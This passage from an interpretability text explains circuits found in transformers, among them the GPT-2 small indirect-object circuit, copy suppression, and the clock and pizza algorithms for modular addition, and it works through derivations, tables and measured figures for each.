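*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) argues that induction heads also play a major role in full language models' general ability to learn from a prompt, beyond literal copying. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested this on artificial token sequences by setting the output of all induction heads to zero. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance. A model with 3 billion did much worse but stayed above chance, so induction heads do not fully explain its performance. Removing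 the same number of other heads had little effect.

### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) applied this approach to a trained language model, GPT-2 small, and the full version of the name-completion task. In "After Mary and John went to the park, John gave a ring to", the right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. The model gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one in 99.3% of cases, with an average difference of 3.56. These figures compare only the two names. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% on the task.

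Wang and colleagues found the circuit by working backwards from the logits with path patching, a form of activation patching. Path patching replaces a head's output with the head's output on a sentence with three unrelated names, but only along chosen routes to later parts of the network. The circuit they found contains 26 of the model's 144 heads, in seven classes. In the table, 9.6 means head 6 in layer 9, counting from 0.

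| Class | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about the first "John" to the next word, "went" |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first and record its position |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | At the second "John", attend to "went" and also record where the first "John" is |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | At the final "to", attend to the second "John" and pass on a signal that steers the name movers away from "John" |
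| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | At "to", attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | At "to", attend to names and lower their logits |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Contribute little normally, but compensate when the name movers are missing |

The evidence is strongest for the name movers. Wang and colleagues passed the representation of each name through a name mover's OV circuit and checked whether the name's logit was among the five highest. It was in over 95% of cases, compared with under 20% for an average head. For the duplicate-token and induction heads, they relied on attention patterns and interventions because they did not have time to check the weights fully.

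They also separated two signals in the output of the S-inhibition heads. One identifies the repeated name and the other its position. By taking the output of these heads from altered sentences, they could invert each signal separately, and the results roughly fitted

logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name

Each variable is 1 for the original signal and −1 for an inverted one, and the name variable is 0 for an unrelated name. With both signals inverted, the formula gives −3.30. The measured value was −3.16, so "John" was the more likely output. Position therefore matters more than the name.

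### Three criteria for a circuit

Wang and colleagues then tested the circuit as a whole. They replaced the output of every head outside the circuit C with that head's average output on sentences with three unrelated names. F(C) is the average logit difference after this replacement. M is the whole model, and C∖K is the circuit without the heads in a set K.

**Faithfulness** requires |F(M) − F(C)| to be small. The gap was 0.46, so the circuit reproduced 87% of the model's logit difference of 3.56.

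**Completeness** requires |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| to be small for every set K of heads in the circuit. If a model contains two separate circuits that each solve the task, describing only one would be faithful but incomplete, because the model would still work with all of that circuit's heads removed. Wang and colleagues could not check every set, so they tested a selection. The gaps were small for random sets and whole classes of heads, but a search that added heads one at a time to widen the gap found sets with gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. The circuit therefore clearly fails this test. These sets mixed heads from several classes, and Wang and colleagues could not identify what the circuit was missing.

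**Minimality** requires that for every head v there is a set K such that removing v as well as K changes F noticeably. Every head passed, but some only barely. Removing head 9.0 or 11.9 changed the logit difference by about 0.04, or 1% of the original.

Faithfulness and completeness can favour different circuits. A simpler circuit with 13 heads, half as many as the full circuit, left out the negative and backup name movers. Its faithfulness gap was only 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's, but tests on random sets and whole classes of heads showed that it was much less complete.

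The circuit helped predict a failure. It relies on detecting a repeated name, so a second mention of "Mary" should confuse the model. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" increased how often the model preferred the wrong name from 0.7% to 23.4%, while an extra mention of "John" lowered it to 0.4%. Wang and colleagues note that one could have found such examples without the circuit, and that their description doesn't fully cover what the heads do on them.

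The circuit also leaves out the neurons, but removing all feed-forward layers after the first reversed the model's preference, with a logit difference of −1.1. The circuit describes how information moves between positions, but not how the feed-forward layers transform it.

### What later work corrected

Wang and colleagues expected the position signal to encode mainly the distance between the two mentions of "John". *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes the main part of this signal as whether the repeated name comes first or second in the opening clause. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found, more specifically, that the signal encodes whether the repeated name comes after "and". Replacing "and" with "alongside" damaged performance, but the model kept 93% of the logit difference under three simultaneous changes that preserved whether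 the repeated name came after "and".

The original analysis also assumed that the name movers' keys carry little information specific to the task. According to *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024), the keys do use a feature that marks a name following "and". This feature helps when the answer is the second name, as in "When John and Mary went", but not when it is the first. The heads therefore work differently in the two word orders, which the original circuit diagram treats alike.

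Wang and colleagues speculated that the negative name movers hedge against confident mistakes. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) gives a much better description of one of them, head 10.7, and found that it behaves the same way throughout ordinary text. If earlier layers predict a word that has already occurred, the head attends to that occurrence and lowers the word's logit. In "All's fair in love and", it suppresses a second "love", which makes "war" more likely.

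Both tables support this. For the QK table, McDougall and colleagues used the word the model is currently predicting as the query, and for 95.72% of the vocabulary, the best-matching source was the same word. In the OV table, 84.70% of tokens have their own logit among the ten they lower most. The researchers then deleted everything else the head does and measured how far the model's output probabilities moved. The remaining behavior accounted for 76.9% of the head's direct effect on the output. This result is stronger than finding the head's role in one task, because it covers general text and measures how much of the effect is unexplained.

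Copy suppression also explains some of the compensation seen with the backup heads, where removing all three name movers reduced the logit difference by only 5%. Without the name movers there is less copying to suppress, so the two negative heads push less against the right answer, which accounts for 39% of the compensation. Wang and colleagues suggested that models learn to compensate because of dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. But copy suppression also appears in models trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the full explanation.

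Even the 87% figure depends on how the circuit is tested. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) points out that Wang and colleagues specified the circuit as connections between heads but tested it by overwriting whole heads. Such choices can change faithfulness scores considerably.

### What attention patterns leave out

An attention pattern gives the weights Aᵢ but not the lengths of the value vectors W_V xᵢ they multiply. For example, when an induction head finds no earlier match, it attends to the first token, where its value vector is small. Suppose a head puts a weight of 0.9 on a first token whose value vector has length 0.1, and 0.1 on a name whose value vector has length 5. The first token contributes a vector of length 0.09, and the name contributes a longer one, of length 0.5, despite its lower weight. Elhage and colleagues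 therefore plot attention weights multiplied by the length of the value vector.

Even this weighted pattern doesn't show the direction of a head's effect. Name movers and negative name movers both attend to names, and only their OV circuits show that name movers raise the logits while negative name movers lower them.

A position can also hold information about other tokens. The S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John", but they mainly read the position of the first "John" there. Their attention to the second "John" doesn't show this, and finding where the information came from required interventions on the earlier heads.

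Finally, the pattern doesn't show why the head attends where it does. In the text about Ana Ruiz, the induction head attends to "Ruiz" because the token before it is "Ana", but the head puts no weight on that first "Ana".

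## Describing a whole circuit that adds modulo 113

The modulo-113 network that Nanda and colleagues trained has a single layer of four attention heads and 512 neurons, small enough for one description to cover it from input to output. They trained it for 40,000 passes through the roughly 3,800 sums in its training set, using weight decay, which keeps shrinking the weights not needed for training. The network memorised these sums early but answered unseen ones correctly only after about 10,000 passes, a delay that researchers call grokking. Nanda and colleagues tracked the circuit through training and showed that it formed gradually before accuracy on unseen sums jumped.

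### The algorithm

In an interview on the podcast AXRP, Nanda explains the algorithm as rotation. For a frequency k, with ω = 2πk/113, the number a stands for a rotation by the angle ωa. Rotating by ωa and then by ωb gives a rotation by ω(a + b). Since 113 steps make exactly k full turns, a sum and its remainder after division by 113 end at the same point on the circle, so the network needs no separate step for the remainder. A possible answer c is scored by rotating back by ωc and taking the cosine of the resulting angle. The cosine is 1 if c is right, because the rotation returns to its starting point, and less than 1 otherwise.

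The network works with the sines and cosines of these angles. An earlier table gave its steps in outline. In full, according to Nanda and colleagues, it does the following for each frequency it uses:

1. The embedding matrix turns a and b into cos ωa, sin ωa, cos ωb and sin ωb.
2. The attention heads and neurons combine these into the waves of the sum:
 cos ω(a + b) = cos ωa cos ωb − sin ωa sin ωb
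 sin ω(a + b) = sin ωa cos ωb + cos ωa sin ωb
3. The neuron-logit map scores every answer c:
 cos ω(a + b − c) = cos ω(a + b) cos ωc + sin ω(a + b) sin ωc
4. The same map adds up these scores over k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and the total is the logit of c.

(The paper has a misprint in the first identity, where the first product reads cos ωa cos ωa.)

Only the second step is hard for a network, because it multiplies two quantities that both change with the input, which a fixed matrix can't do. The embedding is a lookup table with one entry per number, so it can store a wave as easily as any other list of 113 values. In the third step, cos ωc and sin ωc are constants for each answer c, so they can be weights, and the whole step is one matrix multiplication.

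Take 100 + 50 with k = 14. The cosine and sine are −0.768 and 0.640 for 100, and 0.341 and 0.940 for 50. The second step gives

cos 150ω = (−0.768)(0.341) − (0.640)(0.940) = −0.864

sin 150ω = (0.640)(0.341) + (−0.768)(0.940) = −0.504

The right answer, 37, has the same cosine and sine, so its score is 0.864² + 0.504² = 1. For the wrong answer 45, the cosine and sine are −0.890 and −0.455, so the score is 0.864 × 0.890 + 0.504 × 0.455 = 0.998.

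### Why one frequency is not enough

At frequency 14, the wrong answer 45 scores almost as well as the right answer, 37. It is off by 8, and 14 × 8 = 112 is one short of 113, so eight steps end up right next to the starting point. Because 113 is prime, every frequency has a wrong answer like this, but at a different distance from the right one. It is off by 42 at frequency 35, by 11 at frequency 41, by 35 at frequency 42 and by 50 at frequency 52. Adding the waves keeps the peak at the right answer and lowers the scores of these wrong answers.

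With a weight of 1 for each frequency, the scores are:

| Answer off by | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 1 | 0.712 | −0.367 | −0.651 | −0.692 | −0.969 | −1.97 |
| 8 | 0.998 | −0.990 | 0.819 | 0.986 | −0.418 | 1.40 |
| 16 | 0.994 | 0.962 | 0.341 | 0.945 | −0.651 | 2.59 |
| 22 | −0.152 | 0.392 | 0.994 | 0.443 | 0.712 | 2.39 |

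The strongest wrong answer is now the one off by 16, which scores 2.41 below the right answer. With frequency 14 alone, the gap between the right answer and the strongest wrong one is only 0.0015. An answer off by 1 is among the weakest.

Because of the softmax, the right answer's logit has to lead by about 16 for the loss to be as low as this network's 2.4 × 10⁻⁷. A single frequency would need an amplitude of about 10,000 to produce that lead, while the network's five frequencies together need only about 7 each. Weight decay penalises large amplitudes, so it probably favours using several frequencies, but this doesn't explain why the network uses five, or these five in particular.

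### Waves in the embedding

The first evidence comes from the embedding matrix. For each frequency ω, the embedding varies as cos ωa along one direction in the residual stream and as sin ωa along another. The entries of these two directions are the wave coefficients of the embedding matrix's 128 rows. If a frequency plays no role in the embedding, both directions have a length near zero.

Only six of the 56 possible frequencies, the five in the algorithm and frequency 31, have a noticeable length. An arbitrary lookup table would be spread over all 56. Weight decay makes the network easier to interpret because it shrinks whatever the network doesn't use.

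At the five key frequencies, the two directions are also almost equally long and almost perpendicular, so the numbers 0 to 112 lie on a near-perfect circle at each frequency. The ratio of the longest axis to the shortest is between 1.003 and 1.027, based on measurements by Fuentes and colleagues.

Fuentes and colleagues found that the later weights hardly use frequency 31, although it is present in the embedding. Someone who looked only at the embedding would therefore have wrongly included it in the algorithm, for a total of six frequencies. Nanda and Lieberum (2022) mention the extra frequency in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, the original write-up of this work, but say that they don't know why it is there.

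### What the attention heads contribute

All four heads read from the "=" position, and they pay so little attention to "=" itself (0.1% to 0.4% on average) that it can be ignored. The softmax then has only two scores to compare, one for a and one for b, and the weight on a depends on the difference between them:

A₀ = 1 / (1 + exp(−(C[a] − C[b])))

Here C is the "=" column of the head's QK table, with one score per number. A single wave reproduces between 92.4% and 99.1% of the variation in C, depending on the head. The function around the difference is S-shaped, but over the range that occurs in this network a straight line reproduces 97.5% of its variation. Together, these two facts account for the attention formula that the first section gave for head 0, and the other heads follow the same pattern:

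A₀ ≈ 0.5 + α (cos ωa − cos ωb) + β (sin ωa − sin ωb)

The values for each head are:

| Head | Variance explained | Frequency | α | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.03% | 35 | −0.26 | −0.14 |
| 2 | 99.07% | 52 | 0.29 | −0.05 |
| 1 | 98.49% | 42 | 0.27 | −0.04 |
| 3 | 97.91% | 42 | −0.26 | 0.04 |

The formula is an approximation that fails at the extremes. For some pairs, it gives head 0 an attention weight of about 1.09, but attention weights cannot exceed 1.

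To see what attention of this form is good for, write v(a) for the vector that a head passes on when it attends only to a, and g(a) for α cos ωa + β sin ωa. The weight on a is 0.5 + g(a) − g(b), and b gets the rest. The head's output is then

h ≈ ½ (v(a) + v(b)) + (g(a) − g(b)) (v(a) − v(b))

Multiplying out the last part gives, among other things, −g(a)v(b) − g(b)v(a). If v consists of waves too, these terms contain products such as cos ωa cos ωb, which the second step of the algorithm requires.

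Heads 0 and 2 work this way. Each passes on almost nothing but waves at the same frequency as its attention, so the two heads form products at frequencies 35 and 52.

Heads 1 and 3 instead work together to strengthen the plain waves of a and b. Their coefficients are nearly opposite, so when one attends more to a, the other attends more to b. For example, if cos ωa − cos ωb is 1 and the sines are equal, head 1 puts a weight of 0.77 on a and head 3 puts 0.24 on it. Since their OV circuits are almost the same, the products cancel when the network adds the two outputs. This leaves v(a) + v(b), where v contains all five key frequencies. Nanda and colleagues speculate that weight decay keeps the embedding small and the network uses these heads to make up for it.

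This role is visible only when one looks at the two heads together. Head 1's attention formula is as clean as head 0's, so someone who studied head 1 alone could easily conclude that it multiplies waves at frequency 42.

### From the neurons to the logits

The other end of the circuit has the cleanest structure. The neuron-logit map W_L has 57,856 entries. If the network scores answers as claimed, each column has to be a sum of cos ωc and sin ωc at the five key frequencies. The whole map then has the form

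W_L ≈ Σₖ cos(ωₖc) uₖᵀ + sin(ωₖc) vₖᵀ

where each uₖ and vₖ is a list of 512 numbers, one per neuron. A matrix of this form has rank 10, since it combines only ten patterns. The part of W_L that it misses has a size of less than 0.55% of the whole, measured by the square root of the sum of squared entries. The ten lists contain 5,120 numbers, less than a tenth of the original.

This establishes that the output weights can carry out the third step, provided that the neurons supply the right input. The weighted sum uₖ · m of the neuron activations must be proportional to cos ωₖ(a + b), and vₖ · m must be proportional to sin ωₖ(a + b). Nanda and colleagues computed the ten sums for all pairs and compared them with these waves. Their measure was the fraction of variance explained:

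1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the average)

It is 1 for a perfect formula and 0 for one that does no better than always predicting the average.

| k | uₖ · m | Variance explained | vₖ · m | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 44.1 cos ω(a + b) | 93.2% | 44.1 sin ω(a + b) | 93.5% |
| 35 | 42.2 cos ω(a + b) | 96.8% | 41.8 sin ω(a + b) | 96.5% |
| 41 | 44.8 cos ω(a + b) | 97.0% | 44.5 sin ω(a + b) | 97.0% |
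| 42 | 66.6 cos ω(a + b) | 96.4% | 67.8 sin ω(a + b) | 96.4% |
| 52 | 63.0 cos ω(a + b) | 97.4% | 64.5 sin ω(a + b) | 98.2% |

The identities also predict that the two products in each sum have coefficients of equal size. The largest mismatch in the table is at k = 52, where the cosine sum is 60.5 cos ωa cos ωb − 65.5 sin ωa sin ωb. This equals 63.0 cos ω(a + b) − 2.5 cos ω(a − b), so the network also computes a small term that depends on a − b. That term accounts for less than a tenth of the variation that the formula misses at k = 52, and the rest must lie in other waves.

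The cosine and sine sums of a frequency must also be equally strong. Otherwise the logits would contain a wave in a + b + c as well as the intended one in a + b − c. The strengths of the two sums differ by at most 2.4%.

The amplitudes show that frequencies 42 and 52 have about one and a half times the weight of the others, though the overall scale of the weights depends on the lengths chosen for uₖ and vₖ. With the network's relative weights, the strongest wrong answer is off by 22, instead of 16 with equal weights, and gets 49% of the right answer's score. A description that gives the frequencies but not their weights therefore predicts the right answer but the wrong runner-up.

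Finally, Nanda and colleagues fitted the logits themselves with the formula

logit of c ≈ Σₖ αₖ cos ωₖ(a + b − c)

The formula has five adjustable numbers and explains 95% of the variance in the 113³ (about 1.44 million) logits. Fuentes and colleagues used a slightly different measure, centring the logits separately for each pair of inputs, and found that the five frequencies explain 96.9%.

These percentages are averages over a very large number of values, so they don't limit the error for any single sum. Whether the network answers correctly depends on the gap between the logits of the right answer and the highest-scoring wrong one, and a formula could explain 95% of the variance and still get that gap wrong for some pairs. Interventions are better evidence, and they support the description. The loss fell when Nanda and colleagues replaced the real logits with the fitted ones, and it rose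 when they removed any one of the five frequencies.

### Neurons grouped by frequency

Nanda and colleagues tried to fit each neuron's table of 12,769 activations with nine terms at a single key frequency:

- a constant;
- the waves cos ωa, sin ωa, cos ωb and sin ωb;
- the four products of a wave of a with a wave of b.

For 433 neurons, or 84.6% of the neurons, the nine terms explain more than 85% of the variance. The 85% cutoff is arbitrary, but chance can't produce such fits, because nine terms out of 12,769 would explain far less than 1% of the variance in a table of random numbers.

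The neurons therefore fall into groups, one per frequency. The group for k = 14 has 44 neurons, and their columns in the neuron-logit map consist almost entirely of cos ωc and sin ωc at that frequency. Each neuron thus writes to the same frequency it responds to, so the circuit splits into five parallel parts that combine only in the logits.

Nanda adds in the AXRP interview that the activations of a group vary in nine ways, corresponding to the nine terms, but only two combinations affect the logits, cos ω(a + b) and sin ω(a + b). The plain waves of a and b are strong in single neurons, but they cancel when the output weights add up the group. Nanda and Lieberum found only the products in the logits.

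This cancellation is part of the mechanism, and looking at neurons one at a time would not reveal it. The group computes cos ω(a + b) through the weights that combine its neurons, so no single neuron has to compute it.

### Which parts carry over to other networks

The key frequencies depend on the training run. Nanda and colleagues trained four more networks that differed only in their random starting weights. Each used three or four key frequencies, such as 40, 44 and 53 in one of them. Frequency 31, which the main network embeds but doesn't use, was a key frequency in two of the four. Waves of the sum explained between 92.7% and 99.3% of the variance in each output direction, much as in the main network. The same general form of description therefore applies to all these networks, but the frequencies have to be measured again for each one.

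The fit varies more in networks with a different set-up. Nanda and colleagues changed the share of pairs used for training, the number of layers and the modulus. They conclude that every network trained with weight decay that generalised uses some version of the algorithm. In most of these networks, the formula for the logits explains between 84% and 99% of the variance. In one network trained on 80% of the pairs, it explains only 63.9%. That network has only two key frequencies, but it gets more than 99.95% of unseen sums right.

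Networks trained with dropout instead of weight decay fit the pattern less closely. With a dropout rate of 0.2, they used eight or nine frequencies, their embeddings were not concentrated on a few waves, and the formula explained 71% to 74%. They were also somewhat less accurate, at about 99.6%.

The claim that the networks use "the same algorithm" is weaker for those with the lowest figures than for the main network, because the formula leaves a third of the variation in their logits unexplained. We can't tell from the formula alone whether the remainder is harmless noise or part of another method. Later researchers have also questioned whether multiplying waves is the right account, even for networks that fit the formula well.

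### What the description leaves out

The largest gap is in the second step. The description specifies which waves enter and leave the neuron layer, but not how the neurons turn the incoming waves into the outgoing ones. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) makes this criticism, saying that the layer remained a black box.

The attention heads fill only a small part of this gap. Heads 0 and 2 form products at frequencies 35 and 52, and the products of heads 1 and 3 cancel. At frequencies 14, 41 and 42, the multiplication must therefore take place almost entirely in the neurons. Even at 35 and 52, we can't tell from the description how much of the multiplication the heads do.

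Nanda and Lieberum expected attention to do the multiplying, since a head already multiplies its attention weights by the vectors it moves. They were surprised to find that the network also uses ReLU for this. Applying a ReLU to the sum of two waves gives an output that contains roughly the product of the waves, but Nanda and Lieberum call the details "highly convoluted" and leave them to an appendix.

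The nine-term fits don't fill this gap either. A good fit is strong evidence that a neuron works at a particular frequency, but much weaker evidence about how it produces the product terms, or why their coefficients are the right size for the group to add up to a clean wave in a + b. Any function of the two angles ωa and ωb can be written as a sum of waves and products of waves, and the nine terms are the slowest-varying ones. So if a neuron's input contains one frequency, its output will usually fit these terms fairly well, whatever the exact shape of the function.

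He et al. make the related point that earlier work identified single-frequency neurons without fully explaining how those neurons combine into a solution. They explain this for their simpler network, which has no attention.

Several smaller items are also unexplained:

- **The other neurons.** 79 of the 512 neurons fall below the 85% cutoff. Nanda and Lieberum describe a group that belongs to no frequency and is active on every input. For these neurons ReLU changes nothing, so they can only pass on a weighted sum of what they receive. What the network gains from them is unclear.
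- **Frequency 31.** The network spends part of its embedding on a wave that it barely reads.
- **The rest of the logits.** The five-wave formula leaves 5% of the variance in the logits unexplained. Since the loss falls when this part is removed, it doesn't help the network, but the description doesn't say where it comes from.

How serious the main gap is depends on what the description is for. The description is enough to predict the network's answers and to say which weights store the waves. Yip and colleagues set a higher standard, under which someone who understands the neuron layer should be able to bound its output from the weights with much less work than running every input. The 2023 analysis established what the layer computes by recording its activations on all 12,769 pairs, and Yip and colleagues do not count that as understanding the layer's inner workings.

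## Describing what the neurons compute

The account of the modulo-113 network doesn't yet explain how the neurons combine the waves. Listing the layer's outputs for every input wouldn't explain this because, as Yip and colleagues argue, the list would be no simpler than the layer itself.

The networks studied add modulo 59, and their neuron layer has about 131,000 weights. A table of the layer's outputs, with 128 numbers for each of the 3,481 input pairs, has about 446,000 entries, so it is longer than the list of weights it is meant to explain. The table also gives no way to work out what would change if a neuron were missing.

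Yip and colleagues want to bound the layer's output using a number of steps that grows only with the number of weights plus the number of inputs, here about 135,000. Running every input through every weight takes about 456 million steps, the number of weights times the number of inputs.

### The pizza algorithm

Yip and colleagues chose networks in which only the neurons can compute non-linear functions. Each of the four attention heads puts a weight of ½ on a and ½ on b, whatever the numbers are. The heads therefore can't form products of waves, unlike heads 0 and 2 in the modulo-113 network.

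Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, had already described how networks with constant attention add. They call the method the pizza algorithm, and the method from the modulo-113 network the clock algorithm. For each key frequency k, with ω = 2πk/59, the pizza algorithm has four steps:

1. The embedding places a at the point (cos ωa, sin ωa) on a circle, and b at (cos ωb, sin ωb).
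2. Attention averages the two points:
 ½(cos ωa + cos ωb) = cos(ω(a − b)/2) cos(ω(a + b)/2)
 ½(sin ωa + sin ωb) = cos(ω(a − b)/2) sin(ω(a + b)/2)
3. The neurons double the angle, which gives |cos(ω(a − b)/2)| cos ω(a + b) and |cos(ω(a − b)/2)| sin ω(a + b).
4. The output weights turn these into a score for every answer c, and the network adds up the scores over its key frequencies:
 |cos(ω(a − b)/2)| cos ω(a + b − c)

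Geometrically, the second step finds the midpoint between two points on a circle. All pairs with the same sum modulo 59 have their midpoints on one line through the centre, and the regions closest to each line look like pizza slices. Two midpoints on the same line can be on opposite sides of the centre, half a turn apart. Doubling their angles makes the difference a full turn, so both end up in the same direction.

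The factor |cos(ω(a − b)/2)| is the midpoint's distance from the centre. It is close to zero when a and b are almost opposite each other on the circle. Modulo 59, for example, the inputs 27 and 0 are 12 × 27/59 ≈ 5.49 turns apart at frequency 12, which puts them at an angle of 177°. The right answer, 27, therefore gets a score of only 0.027, barely above the other answers. The same pair has factors of 0.73 at frequency 18, 0.34 at 21 and 0.98 at 22, so a network that uses several frequencies can still answer correctly.

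Zhong and colleagues tested the pizza formula by removing everything from the embedding except one circle. The formula then explained about 99.2% of the variance in the logits, while the clock formula, which lacks the extra factor, explained about 75.5%. With only one circle, the network got 32.8% of the sums right.

They also explained how the neurons could, in principle, double an angle. The function |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. The two are equal at 0°, 45° and 90°, while at 22.5° the first is 0.54 and the second is 0.71. Two ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value, since |z| = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z). Four neurons are therefore enough to approximate cos 2t roughly.

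Trained networks use many more neurons. For one frequency in a related network without attention, Zhong and colleagues listed the weights of all 44 neurons involved and checked numerically that the neurons' weighted sum is close to 8 cos(2t + 2), where t = ω(a + b)/2. The list is accurate, but it doesn't explain why these weights produce a wave in 2t.

### Each neuron's output phase is twice its input phase

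Yip and colleagues found the pattern by writing each neuron's weights as a wave with a size and a phase, which is the angle by which the wave is shifted. Constant attention treats a and b alike, so a neuron with phase φ has a pre-activation proportional to

½(cos(ωa + φ) + cos(ωb + φ)) = cos(ω(a − b)/2) cos(ω(a + b)/2 + φ)

Its weight on the answer c is proportional to cos(ωc + ψ), with an output phase ψ. The finding is that ψ ≈ 2φ.

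The neuron responds most strongly when ω(a + b)/2 + φ is 0 or half a turn, depending on the sign of the factor in front. In both cases, ω(a + b) equals −2φ, up to full turns. With ψ = 2φ, the output weight is highest where ωc = −2φ, so each neuron raises the logits of the answers that match the sums it responds to most.

The network that Yip and colleagues analysed most closely has key frequencies 12, 18, 21 and 22. For most of its 512 neurons, a single frequency explains over 96% of the variance in the pre-activation, and a single frequency explains over 98% of the variance in the output weights. These two frequencies are almost always the same for a given neuron. At frequency 12, the rule ψ = 2φ fits with an R² above 0.99.

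Other researchers have also found doubled phases. In *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?*, Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2023) trained a network to add modulo 67 with the inputs already placed on a circle. Five neurons were enough for perfect accuracy. The neurons' input weights were spread almost evenly around a circle, and their output weights turned "twice as fast" from one neuron to the next. The phases were also doubled in He et al.'s 512-neuron network for addition modulo 23.

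The rule even makes sense of the list of 44 neurons. The first one computes ReLU(0.530x − 1.135y + 0.253), where x and y are proportional to cos t and sin t. Since 0.530 cos t − 1.135 sin t = 1.25 cos(t + 65°), its phase is 65° and its size r is 1.25. The target wave, 8 cos(2t + 2), is shifted by 2 radians, or 114.6°, and this shifts every output phase by the same amount. If output weights are also about as large as input weights, the output weight should be r cos(2φ − 114.6°). For the first five neurons on the list, this gives:

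| Weights on x and y | r | φ | Predicted output weight | Printed output weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.530, −1.135 | 1.25 | 65.0° | 1.21 | 1.326 |
| −0.164, −1.100 | 1.11 | 98.5° | 0.15 | 0.179 |
| 1.210, −0.370 | 1.27 | 17.0° | 0.21 | 0.142 |
| −0.478, −1.072 | 1.17 | 114.0° | −0.47 | −0.458 |
| −1.017, 0.799 | 1.29 | 218.2° | 1.02 | 1.101 |

The numbers looked arbitrary in the list, but one short formula comes close to all of them.

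### The sum over neurons as an integral

A single neuron is a poor adder. He and colleagues show this by replacing ReLU with squaring, which makes the algebra exact. One neuron's contribution to the logit of c is then proportional to

cos²(ω(a − b)/2) × [cos ω(a + b − c) + 2 cos(ωc + 2φ) + cos(ω(a + b + c) + 4φ)]

Only the first wave in the brackets is useful. The next one is twice as large and has nothing to do with the sum. But both unwanted waves depend on φ, so they cancel when the network adds up neurons whose phases are spread evenly around the circle.

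With ReLU, the cancellation is exact only for infinitely many neurons, when the sum becomes an integral over all phases. Leaving out the factor |cos(ω(a − b)/2)|, which is the same for every neuron, Yip and colleagues claim that the neurons at one frequency approximate

∫ ReLU[cos(ω(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(ωc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos ω(a + b − c)

with φ running from −π to π. The derivation has four steps.

1. Substitute θ = ω(a + b)/2 + φ and write u for ω(a + b − c). Then ωc + 2φ = 2θ − u. The integrand repeats every 2π, so the limits can stay at −π and π:
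 ∫ ReLU[cos θ] cos(2θ − u) dθ
2. ReLU[cos θ] equals cos θ between −π/2 and π/2 and is zero elsewhere, so the integral becomes
 ∫ cos θ cos(2θ − u) dθ, from −π/2 to π/2
3. Expand cos(2θ − u) = cos 2θ cos u + sin 2θ sin u. The product cos θ sin 2θ has opposite values at θ and −θ, so it integrates to zero. This leaves
 cos u × ∫ cos θ cos 2θ dθ
4. Use cos θ cos 2θ = ½(cos θ + cos 3θ). From −π/2 to π/2, cos θ integrates to 2 and cos 3θ to −⅔, so the result is ½(2 − ⅔) cos u = ⅔ cos u.

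If cos(ω(a − b)/2) is negative, every neuron receives −cos(ω(a + b)/2 + φ) instead. This is the same as adding π to φ, which adds 2π to 2φ and leaves the integral unchanged. That is why the logits contain the absolute value |cos(ω(a − b)/2)|.

A network has finitely many neurons, so it computes the integral approximately, as a sum of rectangles. Each neuron is one rectangle. Its phase determines the rectangle's position, the size of its weights determines the width, and the height is the value of the integrand at that phase. For example, take nine neurons with phases 40° apart, so that each rectangle is 2π/9 ≈ 0.698 wide, and let a + b = c = 0:

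| Phase φ | Activation | Output weight | Height | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.698 |
| 40° and −40° | 0.766 | 0.174 | 0.133 | 0.093 each |
| 80° and −80° | 0.174 | −0.940 | −0.163 | −0.114 each |
| 120° and −120° | 0 | −0.500 | 0 | 0 |
| 160° and −160° | 0 | 0.766 | 0 | 0 |

The areas add up to 0.656, close to the exact value of ⅔. In the trained network, neighbouring phases at frequency 12 are 0.054 radians apart on average, which corresponds to about 116 rectangles. The spacing is uneven, with a standard deviation of 0.049 radians. Across the four frequencies, the sums differ from the integral by 3% to 5% of its average size. The later discussion of proofs covers the error bounds that Yip and colleagues proved for this approximation.

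The derivation also shows that, when ReLU(z) is written as ½z + ½|z|, the ½|z| term produces the entire result. The ½z term integrates to zero because cos θ cos 2θ cancels out over a full circle. He et al. tested a version of this by changing the activation function of their trained network. Accuracy stayed at 100% with |z| in place of ReLU, but fell to 4.1% with z alone, about chance for 23 possible answers.

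*ReLU MLPs Can Compute Numerical Integration* (Yip, Agrawal and Gross, 2024) presents its result as overturning the idea that neurons are merely on-off switches for features. The result is a counterexample to that idea, but the on-off description predicted the answers well in the 2-SAT network discussed earlier, so which kind of description fits depends on the network.

### Secondary frequencies

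If the neurons only computed this integral, the logits should follow the pizza formula. In the network Yip and colleagues examined, the pizza formula fits the logits with an R² of 0.86, and the clock formula fits them better, with 0.98. When they counted only the contribution of the |z| half of ReLU, the R² was 0.99 for pizza and 0.85 for clock. The departure from the pizza formula must therefore come from the ½z half, which should have contributed nothing.

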